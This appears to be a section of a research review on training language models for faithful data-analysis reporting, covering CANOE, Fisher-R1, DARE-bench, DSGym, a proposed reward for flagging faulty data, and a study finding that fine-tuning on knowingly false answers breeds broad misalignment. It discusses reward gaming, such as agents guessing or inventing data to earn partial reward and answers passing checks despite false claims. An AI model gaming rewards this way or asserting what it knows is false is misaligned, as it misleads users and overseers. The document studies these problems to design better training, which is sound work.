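Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need somebody to write the answers in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. CANOE, the method of Si and colleagues, does this with 10,000 synthetic questions. GPT-4o wrote the passages and questions from Wikidata facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. There are four kinds of question:

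- The passage states the answer plainly.
- The model has to combine between two and four facts.
- The model has to find the relevant passage among several.
- The passage contradicts common knowledge.

For each question, the model writes several responses, each with reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. A response earns one point if the short answer matches the reference, one if the long answer passes a separate test, and one if the format is right. Training then favors the responses that scored above the average for that question.

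The test of the long answer is the most useful idea here for data analysis. A program replaces the original passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. If the model still finds the correct short answer, the long answer receives its point. Without this test, the models learned to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write longer answers.

CANOE improved Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%, and Si and colleagues report that their trained models beat GPT-4o. This is good evidence that training on short, checkable answers can improve longer writing. However, a long answer that contains the right fact can pass even if it also makes several false claims. For the car file, a report that gave +0.78 and then explained why powerful engines burn more fuel might well pass.

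### Obeying a source that is wrong

A model that always follows its context will repeat the errors in it. Methods that train on false passages, such as Context-DPO and CANOE, make this worse in one respect, because they always treat accepting the false claim as correct and give no credit for noticing that it is false. If these methods were applied unchanged to data, they would teach a model to report +0.78 for the altered car file without flagging any doubt about it.

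*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) sets a different goal, which it calls situated faithfulness. The model should answer correctly whether or not the supplied text is correct. If A_t is its accuracy with true texts and A_f its accuracy with false ones, the score is

(A_t + A_f) / 2.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without any text, and half the texts it is given are false. If it always follows the text, it gets 100% right with true texts and 0% with false ones, for a score of 50%. By this measure, it would do better to ignore the texts entirely and score 60%. A model that could always tell true texts from false ones would use the true ones and answer from memory otherwise, scoring 80%.

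Situated faithfulness is a sensible goal for a question about the world, such as the safe dose of a drug, but it can reward substitution when the question is about a dataset. A model trained this way might recognize the altered car file as faulty and answer −0.78.

Training can avoid this by scoring the report and the doubt separately.

### Training agents to test hypotheses

Text methods teach a model which source to follow, but a data analyst also has to compute the answer. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this for hypothesis tests. An agent receives a dataset and a research question, chooses a statistical test, runs it in R, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis.

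The training set had 8,642 simulated tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a simulation for each of 27 statistical methods, and the researchers varied the story, sample size and effect size. Each simulation creates a dataset, runs the standard method on it, and saves the result as the answer key. The key is therefore what a correct analysis of that dataset would give, which is the right choice for faithful reporting even though it may differ from the effect built into the simulation.

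Training had two stages. The model first imitated 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the right decision. It then practiced by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 0.9 exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 d.

In this formula, p is the reported p-value and p* is the correct one. The function z converts a p-value to the matching distance from zero on a standard normal curve, capped at 5. The value of d is 1 if the decision whether to reject the null hypothesis is correct. An agent scores zero if it runs no code or leaves out the answer.

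In one training task, the response times of two groups of servers are heavily skewed. The appropriate rank-based test gives p = 0.018, while the more familiar t-test gives p = 0.071, which leads to the wrong decision. The z values are 2.36 and 1.80, so an agent that uses the t-test earns 0.9 × exp(−0.55), or about 0.52, instead of 1.

The researchers tested the agents on 425 tasks from real research and teaching data. The table shows how often a single attempt reached the right decision and how often it also gave a p-value within 0.5 of the correct one on the z scale.

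| Model (2026 tests) | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1 7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

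These are large gains for small models, although even the best one gets only a third of the hard p-values right. Much of the gain seems to come from finishing more tasks. In one run of all 425 tasks, training cut the 7B model's operational failures from 185 to 36. Among the tasks without such failures, the share with the right decision and p-value rose only from 52% (124 of 240) to 54% (212 of 389). The trained model may have finished harder tasks that the original could not, so this comparison may understate its improvement.

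The 7B model remained weak on faulty data. Its success rate rose from 12% to 23% on tasks whose data the researchers had deliberately damaged, compared with 34% to 57% on clean data. Only 60 training tasks contained missing values or outliers. For those tasks, too, the reward depended on the p-value after standard cleaning, and the agent gained nothing by telling the user about the problem.

The reward also can't detect a reversed result, because a correlation of −0.78 has the same two-sided p-value as one of +0.78. An agent that reported the textbook direction for the altered car file, with the correct p-value and decision, would earn the full reward.

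An agent that abstains gets no reward, even if the data can't answer the question, while an agent that guesses can get some. If the correct p-value is 0.5, an agent that guesses 0.06 and doesn't reject the null hypothesis gets a reward of about 0.37. A reward like this adds to the pressure to finish, which may already lead agents to invent missing data.

### Training on other executed analyses

For *DARE-bench*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 6,300 tasks from public datasets on Kaggle. In some, the agent has to follow detailed instructions exactly, and it scores 1 if its predictions match a reference program's and 0 otherwise. In the others, it may use any method and is scored on how accurate its predictions are.

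Reinforcement learning raised the total score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 4.4 to 37.4 out of 100. Here too, much of the gain came from producing valid results more often. When Shu and colleagues counted only successful attempts on the modeling tasks, prediction quality rose from 54 to 63.

Their most relevant finding is that training one skill can damage another. They fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-32B on each kind of task separately and on both together. The table shows its scores on category-prediction tasks.

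| Training tasks | Following instructions | Free choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Free choice only | 11.7 | 45.7 |
| Both | 38.6 | 43.8 |

The model kept nearly all of each gain when it practiced both following instructions and choosing a good method. This supports training related skills together, though these two skills are not the same as reporting data and flagging doubts.

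Nie and colleagues, who audited benchmarks by withholding the data files, also used DSGym to create training data. Agents explored datasets, wrote new questions and answered them by running code. Agents then attempted the same questions in separate runs. A language model judged each attempt on six criteria, including whether the code's output supported the final answer. The researchers kept 2,000 of the resulting examples.

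Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on these examples raised its accuracy from 64% to 86% on DAEval and from 7% to 21% on a set of bioinformatics tasks. Its accuracy on QRData also rose, from 45% to 59%, but the training questions were derived from a sample of QRData, so that gain is weaker evidence of a general skill. The trained model lost less accuracy than other small models when the researchers removed questions that models could answer without the data. This suggests that it relied less on guessing, a change that faithful reporting requires.

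A simpler filter may also help keep a model from learning to imitate analyses of invented data. When preparing 5,613 training examples for *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed attempts whose code did not use the supplied files. They did not test the effect of this filter separately.

### What the training signals check

None of these methods fully checks a written report, and none rewards a warning about the data.

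| Method | What counts as success | Checks the written explanation? | Rewards a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | Preferring the passage's answer to the remembered one | Only through prewritten examples | No |
| CANOE | A correct short answer and a long answer that leads to it | Indirectly | No |
| Fisher-R1 | The p-value and the decision | No | No |
| DARE-bench | The predictions | No | No |
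| DSGym | Approval by a language model | Partly, by comparing the final answer with the output | No |

CANOE's test of long answers could be adapted to close part of this gap. A second model would answer a few questions using only the agent's written report, such as whether fuel economy rises or falls with horsepower and by how much. A program would compare the answers with values computed from the file. This would catch a report whose text contradicts its own table, unless the second model answered from general knowledge instead of the report. Disguising the variable names in the report would reduce that risk. Nobody appears to have trained a data-analysis agent this way.

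### A reward for flags

Training a model to voice doubts requires a reward that makes warnings worthwhile without encouraging constant false alarms. The following scheme is an illustration and comes from no study. A correct flag earns +1, a false flag costs c, and silence earns 0. If the model thinks the data are faulty with probability p, a flag has an expected reward of

p − c(1 − p).

This is positive when

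p > c / (1 + c).

Flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2 for c = 0.25, 0.5 for c = 1, and 0.8 for c = 4. In the car example, the probability of an error was 0.84 under one assumption and 0.34 under another. A model trained with c = 1 should flag the file only in the first case, while one trained with c = 0.25 should flag it in both.

The right threshold c depends on the user. Someone who can check a column in a minute would want a low one, while someone who receives hundreds of automated reports a day would want a higher one.

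The flag should also name the problem. A program that damages a file can record what it changed, so training could reward "one car has zero horsepower" and give no reward for "these data may contain errors". If vague warnings earned a reward, a model could add the same one to every file that looks unusual.

The score for faithful reporting has to remain separate from the reward for flags and carry more weight, so that the model can't make up for a substituted number by warning about the file. Suppose a report earns 2 points if all its statements match the data, plus the reward for any flag. Reporting +0.78 with a correct flag then earns 3 points, +0.78 alone earns 2, and −0.78 with a correct flag earns only 1.

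### Surprising data that are sound

The scheme works only if some surprising datasets in training are sound. If every surprising dataset contains a planted fault, then p is 1 for all of them and flagging is always the better choice, whatever the value of c.

Mixing in sound datasets encourages the model to look for evidence of a fault. Suppose half of the surprising files are faulty. If the penalty for a false flag is c = 1, a model that flags every file scores 0 on average, and a model that flags only the faulty ones scores 0.5 per file. With c = 0.25, flagging every file scores 0.375, so careful checking adds only 0.125. A low penalty therefore encourages warnings but does little to reward telling faulty files from sound ones.

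The share of surprising training files that are faulty also matters. Suppose a suspicious detail is four times as common in faulty files as in sound ones. If half of the surprising files in training are faulty, a file with that detail has an 80% chance of being faulty. If only 10% of the surprising files that users supply are faulty, the chance is 31%. A model trained with c = 1 would flag these users' files when it shouldn't.

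Existing benchmarks could supply much of the training material. TrustDABench includes programs that alter files to create known faults, and SleuthBench's planted patterns could serve as surprising but valid results if the model treats the table as correct. Real findings that looked wrong and later held up would be better, but they are harder to collect.

A simulation in which powerful cars use less fuel could produce the same rows as a coding error. Training on both files would teach the model how likely an error is, but not which file has one. The most useful flag here is a note that the direction of the relationship is surprising, with a question to the user about how the column was made.

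### Flags that are too rare to reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only reward a flag that the model raises. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this problem in a simple game. A key usually opens a chest, but it sometimes fails by chance, and in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they knew exactly what each model expected and what an ideal player would do.

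If the lock changes in 5% of games and a working key fails 20% of the time, the probability of a changed lock after k failures is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better above about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to the ideal probabilities. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, rather than making them repeat the familiar action regardless of the data. This is encouraging for training models to weigh expectations against data.

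The result changed when switching in time was rare in the original games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training made switching even rarer, because the models kept earning rewards with the key.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns the new action from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds. A run expected to include about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

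A rough calculation shows what this could mean for flags. If a model correctly flags a faulty file with probability q, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct flag with probability

1 − (1 − q)^8.

For q = 5%, this is 34%, so 35 successful groups would take about 100 groups on faulty files. For q = 0.1%, they would take about 4,400 groups. The threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters playing a game, and it changed with the training settings, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the requirement grows as q falls.

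One remedy is to train the model first on supervised examples of good flags, so that it already raises some when reinforcement learning starts. Fisher-R1 used this order for hypothesis tests. On the easy tasks, the 7B model's success rate on both the decision and the p-value was 44% with reinforcement learning alone and 66% when it imitated worked analyses first. This order has not been tested for flags.

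### Training models to say what they do not believe

Training on altered datasets may also have side effects. A model trained to write "fuel economy rises with horsepower" learns to assert something it has good reason to think false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this kind of training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, none harmful in itself, about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, then tested the trained models for misaligned behavior with unrelated questions. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the worse the trained model behaved. The models' general ability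 changed little.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time, for example by claiming that the United Kingdom had voted to remain in the European Union. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. Others came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the claim was true. Training on the first kind of answer caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Models that still represented the true fact internally while asserting the false one tended to be the most misaligned.

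This is especially concerning in data analysis, because a good analyst has to keep the original belief. Making a model believe that powerful cars use less fuel might reduce the misalignment, but the model would then have no reason to suspect the altered file. It is probably safest to have the model say something it can believe.

Adding the words "in these data" might be enough to avoid the harm. The sentence "In these data, fuel economy rises with horsepower" is true of the altered file, whatever the model has learned about cars. If the harm comes from asserting a falsehood, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest, a true statement about a file should not cause it. Flagging any doubt would make the model's own view clearer.

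Their study did not test this. The instructions for writing the training answers banned hedges, corrections, and phrases such as "based on" and "according to". The researchers removed these instructions before training, so each example contained only a question and a false answer. In data analysis, the context would also contain the file that supports the claim.

Context-DPO lies between these cases. Its prompts contain the false passages, but its preferred answers state the false facts without attributing them to the passages. Bi and colleagues tested the trained models for general knowledge but not for misaligned behavior, so it is unknown whether having the source in the prompt is enough to prevent it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only one form of supervised fine-tuning, on Qwen and Gemma models, and their results may not apply to DPO or reinforcement learning.

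An experiment could settle much of this by training three copies of one model on the same altered datasets, each with different target answers. The first copy would learn to state the surprising result as fact, the second to attribute it to the data, and the third to attribute it and flag the likely fault. A fourth copy would train on the unaltered datasets as a control. Researchers would then measure faithful reporting, false alarms and misaligned answers in all four. Until someone runs this experiment, developers who train on altered data have reason to write training answers that attribute every surprising claim to its dataset, and to test the finished model for misalignment on unrelated questions.
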